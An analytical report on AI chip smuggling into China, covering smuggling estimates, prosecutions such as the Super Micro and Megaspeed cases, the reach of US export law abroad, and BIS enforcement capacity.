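The first widely used estimate, published in October 2023 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave even odds that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled into China in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) put the median for 2024 at around 140,000, about eleven times as many.

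They had much better evidence by then. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, including one $120 million order for 2,400 H100s. The authors also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Among the listings that stated how much stock the seller had, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for single cards. If those averages held for all 132 listings, the total would be just under 100,000 chips.

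Grunewald and Fist called these listings patchy and probably unreliable. Some are likely to be fake or for counterfeit goods, and several sellers may be offering the same stock. But a buyer who wants thousands of chips would probably negotiate directly rather than through a public listing. The listings are good evidence that a market existed but weak evidence of its size.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The table shows the medians and 90% intervals from Epoch AI's comparison.

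| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Zakaria | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The medians are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI took much of its vendor model from CNAS, and all three depend on the same few newspaper investigations. If those reporters happened to meet unusually busy vendors, every estimate in the table is too high.

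The estimates differ more in H100-equivalents than in number of chips because they are based on different mixes of chip models. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half the smuggled chips were Blackwells, whereas Zakaria assumed more H100s. The Super Micro charges and the Financial Times investigation both support a large Blackwell share.

### The main cases

The known cases vary greatly in size and in how far they have progressed in court. The table separates allegations from guilty pleas, and its last column gives the comparison that could have exposed each diversion earlier.

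| Case | Quantity | Countries | Legal steps | Revealing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | About $2.5bn of servers sold to an intermediary; at least $510m allegedly sent to China | US, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, two fugitives | The intermediary's orders and its data-centre capacity |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Singapore, Malaysia, allegedly China | Under US investigation; company not charged | Import records and Nvidia's counts at data centres |
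| Singapore server fraud | $390m of servers | Singapore, Malaysia | Three people arrested in early 2025 | The destination given by the buyers and the onward shipments |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | US, China | Guilty plea | The domestic invoice and the export filing |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | US, Malaysia, Thailand, China | Four people charged in November 2025 | The order and the buyer's line of business |
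| Taiwan indictment | High-end AI servers | Taiwan, China | Nine people indicted in August 2026 | The allegedly forged documents and the actual recipient |

In most of these cases the two pieces of information were in different hands, and nobody compared them in time.

The firmest figure, and one of the smallest, comes from the case of Hao Global, a Houston shell company that bought chips from Lenovo inside the United States. Epoch AI records that, according to the plea deal, 1,776 of the company's H100s are believed to have reached China. That is about 0.6% of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's database, and almost everything else in the database was still an allegation when Epoch AI published it in April 2026.

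The case of Janford Realtor, a Florida company, is smaller still. It involved 400 A100s, equivalent to about 126 H100s. The case is useful because an order for data-centre chips from a company with an estate agent's name is a textbook red flag for the seller.

Singapore authorities arrested three people on suspicion of misrepresenting the final destination of servers worth $390 million that had gone to Malaysia. Epoch AI has two entries, of $140 million and $250 million, that add up to the same amount and represent about 15,600 H100s. Both work out at exactly $25,000 a chip, so Epoch probably calculated the number of chips from the dollar value rather than counting them. The arrests don't establish where the servers went after Malaysia. Some or all may have reached China, but even a fraud conviction might not show this, because it could rest on the false statement alone.

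In the Taiwanese case, some of the accused worked for the companies that are supposed to check buyers. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) carries an Ars Technica report that the nine people indicted include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees. Prosecutors allege that the defendants helped forge documents to hide illegal exports to China. If they are right, a check that relies on paperwork from the seller's staff would have failed, however carefully an official read it.

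Some prosecutions add nothing to the estimates. In the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, prosecutors allege that three people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and planned to send them to China through Thailand. Such an attempt is evidence of demand, but it counts as smuggling in the estimates only if the chips left the United States.

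### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The official account, the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, does not name Super Micro, but the company has since confirmed its connection to the case.

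Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men allegedly got executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1" in the court papers, to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repackaged the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, though nobody involved had a licence to export them there. Super Micro's compliance staff were given false documents that named Company-1 as the end user.

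Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these contained about 80,000 chips, or some 10,000 servers with eight chips each. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but give no specific figure for the rest of the alleged diversion. At the same average price and mix of chips, the $510 million represents about 16,000 chips or 29,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of everything in Epoch AI's database.

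For the rest of the $2.5 billion in sales, the indictment alleges that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China. This inference is reasonable if the company's capacity was as small as prosecutors say, but a jury may want more evidence, and the defence can dispute both the capacity and the destination. The $2.5 billion is therefore best read as the value of the suspicious sales, of which prosecutors say they can trace at least $510 million to China.

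*The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang denied any diversion that same May, pointing out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. A freight company can still move a system too heavy for a suitcase in an ordinary-looking consignment, which is how the Super Micro servers allegedly travelled.

#### The inspections

Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025, about three months after the $510 million of shipments. Prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared for the visit by filling a rented warehouse with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of the machines that Company-1 had bought and that had already gone to China.

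The Commerce Department later arranged its own inspection of Company-1's purchases. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared for it by putting labels and serial numbers on some of the same replicas and packing them in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men at work, and the Justice Department published some of the images.

The department describes the second display as an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether the replicas fooled the inspectors. The episode shows why counting boxes and reading labels is a weak test, because a replica that cannot run a program can still carry a valid serial number.

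An earlier diversion worked differently. Grunewald and Fist recount an investigation by The Information into the $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia's staff. A broker in Malaysia helped the Chinese buyer set up a local company and rented data-centre space for the chips to satisfy any inspectors from Nvidia. Some weeks after the chips arrived in Malaysia, they went on to China. The inspectors would have seen real chips in a real data centre, but they could not have learned from a single visit how long the chips would stay.

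#### The plea and the new charges

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that he admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. His plea makes it hard to deny that a scheme existed, but it doesn't establish the total diverted or bind Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026).

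On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth man, the Chinese businessman Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against him, Liaw and Chang. A superseding indictment replaces an earlier one, usually to add defendants or charges. Shao allegedly paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the buyers were. One of these companies makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to the Justice Department, as reported in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

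The new allegations also describe how a refused customer might keep buying. Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. According to the indictment, as summarised in Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks, and Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao. In a text, Liaw allegedly named Megaspeed as the real buyer. The summary does not establish that Super Micro delivered those servers. If the allegation is true, the hold blocked orders in Megaspeed's name, but a senior executive knew that an order in another company's name could get round it.

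Shao and Chang are fugitives. Liaw's lawyers declined to comment on the new indictment, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Super Micro, which prosecutors have not charged, blamed "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process. Nvidia said it was cooperating with the government. It has also delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export-control violations and reviews its disclosures.

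The "rogue individuals" defence is partly plausible, since the forged papers allegedly deceived Super Micro's own compliance team, among others. But Liaw was a co-founder who sat on the board, and Company-1 was a customer worth billions of dollars. A compliance department that takes the sales side's word about such a customer is unlikely to catch an executive who lies to it.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, which is generally lawful if the chips stay outside China. The company is also suspected of diverting chips into China, which would require a licence. Headlines about "Chinese access" to Megaspeed's chips often conflate the two.

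The figure of 50,000 missing chips comes from a comparison of two counts that Bloomberg reported. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed-owned equipment with the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at the sites it checked:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

More than a third of the imported chips were therefore not in Nvidia's count. Some could have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, and the two counts may not be from the same day. Megaspeed could also have sold some lawfully, so Epoch AI let its estimate of the number that reached China range from zero to 50,000. An inventory of serial numbers, taken on one date and matched to the import records, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

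Megaspeed also kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia said it had cut the company off in 2025, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on another Bloomberg investigation. The later imports don't prove that Nvidia broke its own ban, because chips can arrive months after a sale, and these may have come from server builders that didn't know about the ban.

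US investigators began looking at Megaspeed in 2024. The Commerce and Justice Departments normally do not discuss open investigations, but the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE ON MEGASPEED* (2026) gave a public update in November. US officials had checked the company in person in Singapore in June 2025 with local law enforcement, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

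Singapore's police found no offence. But they warned Alice Huang, the former executive, and barred her from re-entering the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The police finding doesn't show that Megaspeed complied with the EAR, because a sale can break the EAR without breaking Singaporean law, so the American and Singaporean conclusions could both be right.

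Megaspeed says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures to comply with US export controls. The December indictment does not charge the company or name Alice Huang, although The Straits Times quotes a source who identifies her as "Owner-1" in the document. Jensen Huang had told lawmakers the week before that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips.

The indictment strengthens the suspicion of diversion but doesn't explain the 50,000 missing chips. The servers Shao allegedly ordered through front companies and sent to China might never have appeared among Megaspeed's own imports, in which case they would be in addition to the gap Bloomberg found. But if some of Shao's orders are also part of the $2.5 billion in the March charges, adding them to the total would count them twice. Epoch AI concluded in April that Megaspeed and Company-1 were probably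 different companies, which reduces the risk of double counting in its database but doesn't remove it from later estimates.

### What the detected cases miss

Prosecutors can only charge the schemes they find, and some kinds are easier to find. The largest US cases involve American suppliers, staff who could be arrested in the United States, or both. Schemes with repeated orders leave more messages and payment records, and each new partner is another possible witness. When investigators catch someone in such a scheme, they can often reconstruct several years of earlier shipments, which is one reason Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illicit trades.

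The number of known cases also depends on how many people are looking for them. Grunewald and Fist found in 2025 that BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. They estimated that the profits from three reported smuggling cases in 2024 exceeded the agency's $55 million budget for export enforcement that year. With so few investigators, BIS would likely find few cases whether smuggling was modest or huge. The run of charges in 2026 may likewise reflect greater attention to the problem rather than more smuggling.

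Chinese procurement records, like the contracts that C4ADS examined, can identify chip users whom no prosecutor has mentioned, because the records don't depend on catching a seller. Yang (2026) reports on more of these records in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. However, a private AI company has no reason to publish what it bought from a smuggler.

There is a standard way to estimate what two incomplete lists have both missed, and it would replace the guess about detection with a measurement. Suppose researchers gathered the serial numbers of 200 smuggled chips in China, and 50 of them matched chips already in investigators' files. If the 200 were a fair sample, the detection rate would be

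50 / 200 = 25%

So far the evidence doesn't allow this. Epoch AI could not tell how many of the servers in the Financial Times investigation came from the Super Micro scheme, because the newspaper named several brands without giving each one's share. A sample would also have to include chips in private data centres, where outsiders can't read the labels.

The least visible trade probably involves no American company after the first sale. A reseller in one Asian country can buy a used server from a firm in another and sell it to a buyer in a third. US investigators then have no US employee to arrest or US bank account to search, which leaves them much less to work with than they had in the Super Micro case.

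## How far does US law reach a buyer or reseller abroad?

US export law covers a very wide range of foreign sales. A sale of AI chips between two Asian companies can break it even if no American takes part. But the US government's ability to detect and punish violations depends heavily on other governments and on whether the seller needs anything from the United States.

### Which foreign sales the law covers

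Many countries control only exports from their own territory, but the United States also controls what happens to the goods afterwards. The *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024), a guide for companies abroad from the Departments of Commerce, Treasury and Justice, says that "the law follows the goods." It gives the example of a US exporter that ships an item to a distributor in the United Arab Emirates and asks it to send the item on to Iran. Both companies could be liable. If an item would need a licence to go from the United States to a certain country, a foreign company generally needs one to send it there too, even if it has held the item in stock first.

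An item can fall under the EAR without needing a licence. For example, an old American graphics card falls under the EAR anywhere in the world, but its owner can lawfully sell it to most people in most countries.

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, but the EAR still covers them through the foreign direct product rule. An item meets the rule's manufacturing test if a factory made it with certain US technology or software, or with equipment that is itself a product of US technology. Nearly every advanced chip meets this test because chip factories around the world use American machines. The rule's other test depends on the type of item and, in some versions of the rule, its destination or recipient. The version for AI chips applies to all destinations, and the November 2026 rule on remote access kept that scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote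 Access* (2026).

The rule is decades old, but BIS made it a major tool in 2020, when it extended US controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The first penalty under the Huawei version came in 2023. Seagate, a Californian hard drive maker, and its Singapore affiliate agreed to pay $300 million over allegations that they had shipped millions of drives to Huawei without a licence.

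The de minimis rule deals with foreign products that contain American parts or software. Such a product falls under the EAR if the controlled US content exceeds 25% of its value, or 10% for a few destinations such as Iran. "Controlled" content is content that would itself need a licence for the same destination. Take a $100,000 machine built in Germany with $20,000 of such content:

20,000 / 100,000 = 20%

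The de minimis rule leaves the machine outside the EAR on its way to most countries but not on its way to Iran.

This threshold rarely helps sellers of AI servers, because accelerators usually make up most of a server's value, and a product below the threshold still falls under the EAR if the foreign direct product rule covers it. The EAR therefore almost certainly apply to an H100 or any newer chip, no matter who owns it or how many times it has changed hands. The harder legal question has been whether a sale to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence.

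### The headquarters rule

Before late 2023, a Chinese company could get restricted chips delivered to a subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence, because the licence requirement depended on the destination. On 17 November 2023, BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, wherever the company itself was located.

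In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The problem began when this rule moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips to another section of the EAR, making it part of the new worldwide requirement. The requirement for less powerful controlled chips stayed where it was. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it.

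Companies then had to work out whether the older requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes uncertainty across the trade about this. The repeal didn't come for a long time. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, knew of no formal step Commerce had taken towards it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found on 12 May 2026 that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, although Commerce was operating as if it had repealed it.

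At the end of that month an anonymous memo circulated in Washington, warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened". BIS responded on Sunday 31 May with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which said that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, call this a rare weekend release. On 17 June BIS added, in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the chips.

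#### Had there been a gap?

BIS says there was none. On its reading, the May 2025 announcement suspended only the Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements", and the headquarters requirement dated from 2023. The alternative reading would also have the odd result that a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence for the weaker controlled chips, whose rule had never moved, but not for B200s.

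The argument for a gap starts from what BIS told companies at the time. GAO described the policy as a blanket refusal to enforce the Diffusion Rule, which by then included the headquarters requirement for the best chips. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that officials disagreed over whether the administration had accidentally opened a loophole. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, treats the gap as real.

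GAO's finding that the requirement is still in force supports BIS's legal position, but it doesn't show that BIS was enforcing the requirement. The number of licences BIS demanded for such sales between May 2025 and May 2026, or the number of cases it opened, would be much better evidence of enforcement, but neither figure appears to be public. Most likely, the requirement existed throughout and some sellers reasonably doubted that anyone would enforce it.

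The number of chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in that year is even less certain. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which one unnamed supply-chain source put it in the hundreds of thousands. That would be comparable to Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 chips smuggled into China in 2025, but the two figures measure different things, since a subsidiary's chips could have stayed in Malaysia. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for it because Commerce had already set out the requirement in a letter to the company. Distributors and server builders may not have received such a letter, so there could still have been a gap further down the supply chain.

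The guidance gave no amnesty for earlier sales. It referred companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, and the government normally has five years to bring a case. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* warns that BIS can now pursue sales to such subsidiaries under strict liability, so a seller can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know who the buyer's parent was. A criminal case over a sale from the disputed year would be hard to win, because prosecutors would have to prove a wilful breach of a rule that some officials thought was suspended.

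Until BIS gives further notice, the guidance doesn't require genuine data-centre operators that otherwise comply with the EAR to stop the "use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of their chips. "Disposal" matters for the second-hand market, but BIS doesn't define it. Reading it as permission to sell to anyone would be risky, since a resale is a new transaction and may need its own licence.

### Finding out about a sale abroad

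Inside the United States, BIS can demand a company's export records and prosecutors can get a search warrant, but neither power works in Malaysia, for example. US officers need the host government's agreement to work there, and a company can refuse to show them its warehouse or sales ledger unless local authorities compel it. When US officials checked Megaspeed in Singapore in 2025, they went with local law enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments.

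BIS has some leverage over a company that wants more American goods. It can make site visits a condition of a licence, and it can put a company it could not check on its Unverified List, which makes further purchases harder. Neither measure has much effect on a reseller that never applied for a licence and buys its stock locally.

China is the hardest case. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had trouble inspecting even licensed users there, who agreed to conditions to get their chips. In January 2026, the United States nevertheless began considering licences to export Nvidia's H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to China. The licences require sellers to identify later users and restrict resale. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that these conditions will be difficult to audit because buyers can redirect chips after import and hide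 the real user behind a shell company.

#### How much checking BIS can do

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can check a foreign buyer before approving a sale (a pre-licence check) or look for the goods afterwards (a post-shipment verification). Its *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year to September 2025, of which only 54 were pre-licence checks.

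Those 1,840 post-shipment checks cover everything BIS controls, from machine tools to chemicals, and there is no separate figure for AI chips. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 17 for every check. This ratio is only a rough guide, because one licence can cover several shipments and many exports need no licence.

Export control officers, the BIS staff posted at US embassies and consulates, did about 88% of the checks. Congressional text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) gives their number in 2025 as 11, with dozens of countries having no officer assigned to them. If 11 officers did all of that work, each of them averaged

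0.88 × 1,840 / 11 ≈ 147

checks a year, or about three a week, often across several countries. That leaves little time to test whether a server works or to compare serial numbers with a shipping file. The real average may be lower if BIS posted more officers during the year.

Its capacity has grown since then. The table combines figures from testimony by the head of BIS enforcement (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*) and the head of BIS (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The 2025 officer count is the one in the congressional text.

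| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement funding | $87m | $122m | $301m |
| Enforcement positions | – | 299 | 669 |
| Officers posted abroad | 11 | 25 | 65 |

The 2027 column shows the administration's request, but Congress sets the actual budget. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) reports that the request for BIS as a whole is $450 million and 1,077 positions, a funding increase of 91.5%. That implies a current budget of about $235 million. Most of the new money would go to enforcement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more agents, 57 staff to generate leads and help with prosecutions, and 38 engineers who could serve as technical witnesses.

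Kessler told Congress in July that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The request would slightly more than double its size. Peters said violators exploit the agency's limited numbers by diverting more goods and using more complex international networks.

Funding a position also doesn't guarantee a trained officer in the right country. GAO found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, but that the agency had no long-term plan for the staff it needed. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the Commerce Department as a whole had lost roughly a fifth of its staff. She asked BIS how many of its own staff had left, which suggests that the number wasn't public.

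More officers would mostly help with checks on the first foreign owner. A post-shipment check starts from an export that BIS knows about, so the officer visits the company named in the file. If that company has since sold the chips, the visit may reveal that they are gone. To find them, the officer would have to persuade each later owner to share its records.

### Punishing a company with nothing in the United States

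The simplest punishment is a civil penalty, which BIS can impose on a foreign company without going through a foreign court. The maximum is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Peters called this too low to deter violations and noted that the equivalent law for weapons allows about $1.2 million per violation. A higher maximum would matter to companies that pay, but a reseller with no US bank account, property or customers can often ignore the fine, because courts generally don't collect another country's fines.

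The record penalty totals are less relevant to foreign resellers than they look, because most of the money came from two large Californian companies that can't escape the US legal system. BIS imposed about $108 million in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, including $95 million on Cadence Design Systems. The other 52 cases averaged about $250,000. In the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, the total was just over $258 million, including $252 million on Applied Materials.

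Exyte Management, a German engineering company, paid $1.5 million for failing to prevent in-country transfers to companies on the Entity List. BIS does therefore penalise transfers inside a foreign country, at least when it learns of them and the company has reasons to settle, such as a reputation to protect.

#### The Entity List and denial orders

When a reseller is on the Entity List, its suppliers, American or foreign, need a licence to sell it the items that the listing covers. Large distributors will normally stop selling to it, and banks and other customers may become wary too. The listing affects the reseller indirectly, through the companies that do business with it, so it can hurt even a reseller with no US assets.

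The list applies to companies by name, however. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Honor, a business that Huawei sold to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't list Honor separately, and Honor was able to resume partnerships with US suppliers. A small reseller can do something similar at much lower cost by registering a new company. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to extend listings automatically to companies that listed firms own, though the rule would not cover a new company registered in the name of a relative of the owner. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

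The list needs constant updating to keep up with new names, and BIS has largely stopped adding to it. According to Warren's letter, BIS added nobody between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026, compared with 465 entries in 2023. The letter also cites a Reuters report that the agency had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. Warren is a Democrat and a critic of the administration, but additions to the list are public, so her count is easy to check.

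A denial order is broader because it bars a company or person from taking part in transactions involving items under the EAR, whether as buyer or seller, and bars others from supplying that party with those items. BIS can issue a temporary order before any conviction. It did so in 2023 against the Aratos Group, a network of defence companies in the Netherlands and Greece, after US prosecutors charged its president in connection with procurement for Russian intelligence. A suspended order can also deter a company from breaking a settlement. Seagate, for instance, risks losing its export privileges if it breaks the terms of its agreement within five years.

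Denial orders are most effective when the target needs continuing supplies. BIS has used them against Russian airlines and published a list of individual aircraft that it says were involved in violations. Anyone who services one of those aircraft without permission also violates the EAR. Aircraft need parts and maintenance wherever they go, so the order is an ongoing problem for their operators, whereas an eight-chip server can run for years with a few spare parts and no outside technician.

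#### Indictment and extradition

A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Prosecutors can charge a foreigner who has never visited the United States, but they normally need the person in custody to get a conviction. They usually have to ask another government for extradition or wait for the person to travel. The United States has extradition treaties with Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand but not with China or Taiwan. Even under a treaty, the conduct usually has to be a crime in the other country too.

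US prosecutors can reach buyers abroad when other governments cooperate, as a case from the Baltic states shows. In 2022 they charged four people and two companies in Latvia and Estonia over an attempt to send a computer-controlled grinding machine to Russia. The buyers had allegedly lied to US and Latvian officials about where it was going. Authorities intercepted the machine in Latvia, two defendants pleaded guilty, and the United States obtained about $826,000 in forfeitures. One man was sentenced to 33 months in prison. Latvia and Estonia strongly opposed Russia's war in Ukraine, and a country with less at stake might not have helped as much.

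Charges have some effect even without an arrest, because the accused can't safely travel to many countries, and banks and suppliers can read the indictment. A trader who lives in China and works through other people's companies may find that tolerable. In the Super Micro case, Steven Chang has been a fugitive since prosecutors announced the first charges in March 2026. Sam Shao, whom they added to the case in December, is also a fugitive.

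BIS's investigations led to 65 convictions of individuals and companies in fiscal 2025. The cases in its annual report include firearms smuggled to Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela and a drone scheme tied to drug trafficking, so the figure isn't a count of people who diverted AI chips.

### A used-server sale from Malaysia to Thailand

Suppose a Malaysian reseller buys 20 used H100 servers from a local data centre and sells them to a company in Thailand for $4 million. The reseller rents an office and has a local bank account, but owns no property in the United States.

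The EAR apply because the foreign direct product rule covers the chips. Sending the servers to Thailand is a reexport. In October 2026 the reseller would generally have needed a licence only if there was a problem with the buyer, such as a Chinese ultimate parent or a place on the Entity List, or if the reseller knew that the servers would go on to China. Since 19 November the sale has needed a licence unless the Thai buyer is headquartered in the US or has a US parent. The reseller's purchase from the data centre is an in-country transfer and may also need a licence.

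Suppose US law doesn't apply to the resale. No US export filing exists for it. Malaysian customs has an export declaration and Thai customs has an import entry, but both may describe the goods as little more than "servers". BIS's files list the data centre as the last holder, if they list the chips at all. An officer who happened to visit the data centre would find the machines missing, and an honest operator would name the reseller. The officer would then need the reseller's consent or Malaysian help to learn the Thai buyer's name.

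If BIS did piece the sale together, it could seek a penalty of up to

2 × $4 million = $8 million

but it would probably struggle to collect. Putting the reseller on the Entity List would do real damage if most of its income came from selling new Dell or Lenovo servers. If it lived on surplus from local data centres, it could lose very little, and its owner could start again under another name. An indictment would need proof that the owner knew the sale was unlawful, and then an extradition.

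The Thai buyer might have more to lose than the seller. The EAR also forbid a person to use, service or resell an item knowing that it was transferred unlawfully. A data centre that bought the servers in good faith and later learned that the transfer was unlawful could be left with $4 million of equipment that would be illegal to run without BIS's permission. This risk would hardly matter to a buyer that meant to send the servers to China.

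### Control of supply

The best argument that US law reaches far is that only firms that depend on US business can supply these chips in quantity. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them with American equipment, and a few server builders and distributors handle much of the rest. A foreign company that wants next year's chips has to stay on good terms with those firms, even if it owns nothing in the United States.

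The Seagate case supports this. After the Huawei rule took effect, Seagate's two main competitors stopped selling hard drives to Huawei, apparently without BIS having to penalise them. Seagate kept selling and paid a $300 million penalty. Large companies evidently take the rule seriously even when the goods are made outside the United States.

Supply also matters more for large diversions than for small ones. Company-1 and Megaspeed, the buyers in the two largest suspected diversions, each bought billions of dollars' worth of new equipment, which used-equipment dealers could hardly have provided. A supplier can stop a trade on that scale by refusing to sell, if it notices the problem and the buyer can't order through somebody else. An American company sold the servers in the Super Micro case, so jurisdiction wasn't the obstacle.

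The opposing argument is that the traders who move chips at the end of the chain are small and easy to replace. Setting up a new company may cost a few thousand dollars, while BIS has to investigate, agree a listing with other departments and publish it. Even at the 2023 rate of 465 entries a year, across all industries and countries, BIS couldn't keep pace with traders willing to change names every few months.

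If those traders need new chips, each new shell company has to persuade a distributor or server builder to sell to it, and an order for 500 servers from a company with no history is a fairly obvious red flag. Control of supply therefore still works against small resellers who need new chips. It largely fails when the chips are already abroad and their owners want to sell, because a local data centre clearing out old racks may never ask Nvidia or BIS about the buyer.

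US leverage over resale is therefore likely to weaken as the chips abroad age. Cutting off future Nvidia deliveries would be a serious threat to a cloud company that plans to replace its H100s with newer chips, but a much weaker one to the dealer who buys the old machines.

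## Which rules already depend on the quantity of computing power?

Most US chip controls have no minimum quantity. If a buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese, a single H100 needs a licence just as 10,000 do. Since the 1990s, US officials have also written a few rules that depend on how much computing power a company ships, holds or rents out. Most of those aimed at AI chips never took effect or are no longer in force.

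The table converts each threshold into H100-equivalents, using the H100's total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800.

| Rule | Threshold | H100-equivalents | Who must act | Does resale count? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-shipment computer reports | A level of 64-bit performance | No simple equivalent | Exporter | No | Still in the code in July 2026 |
| 2023 executive order and 2024 proposal | 10^20 operations per second in one cluster | About 101,000 | Holder of the cluster | Only if a whole cluster changes hands | Order revoked; proposal never final |
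| AI Diffusion Rule, small orders | 26.9m TPP per buyer per year | About 1,700 | Exporter or reexporter | Yes, for reexports | Never enforced; rescinded |
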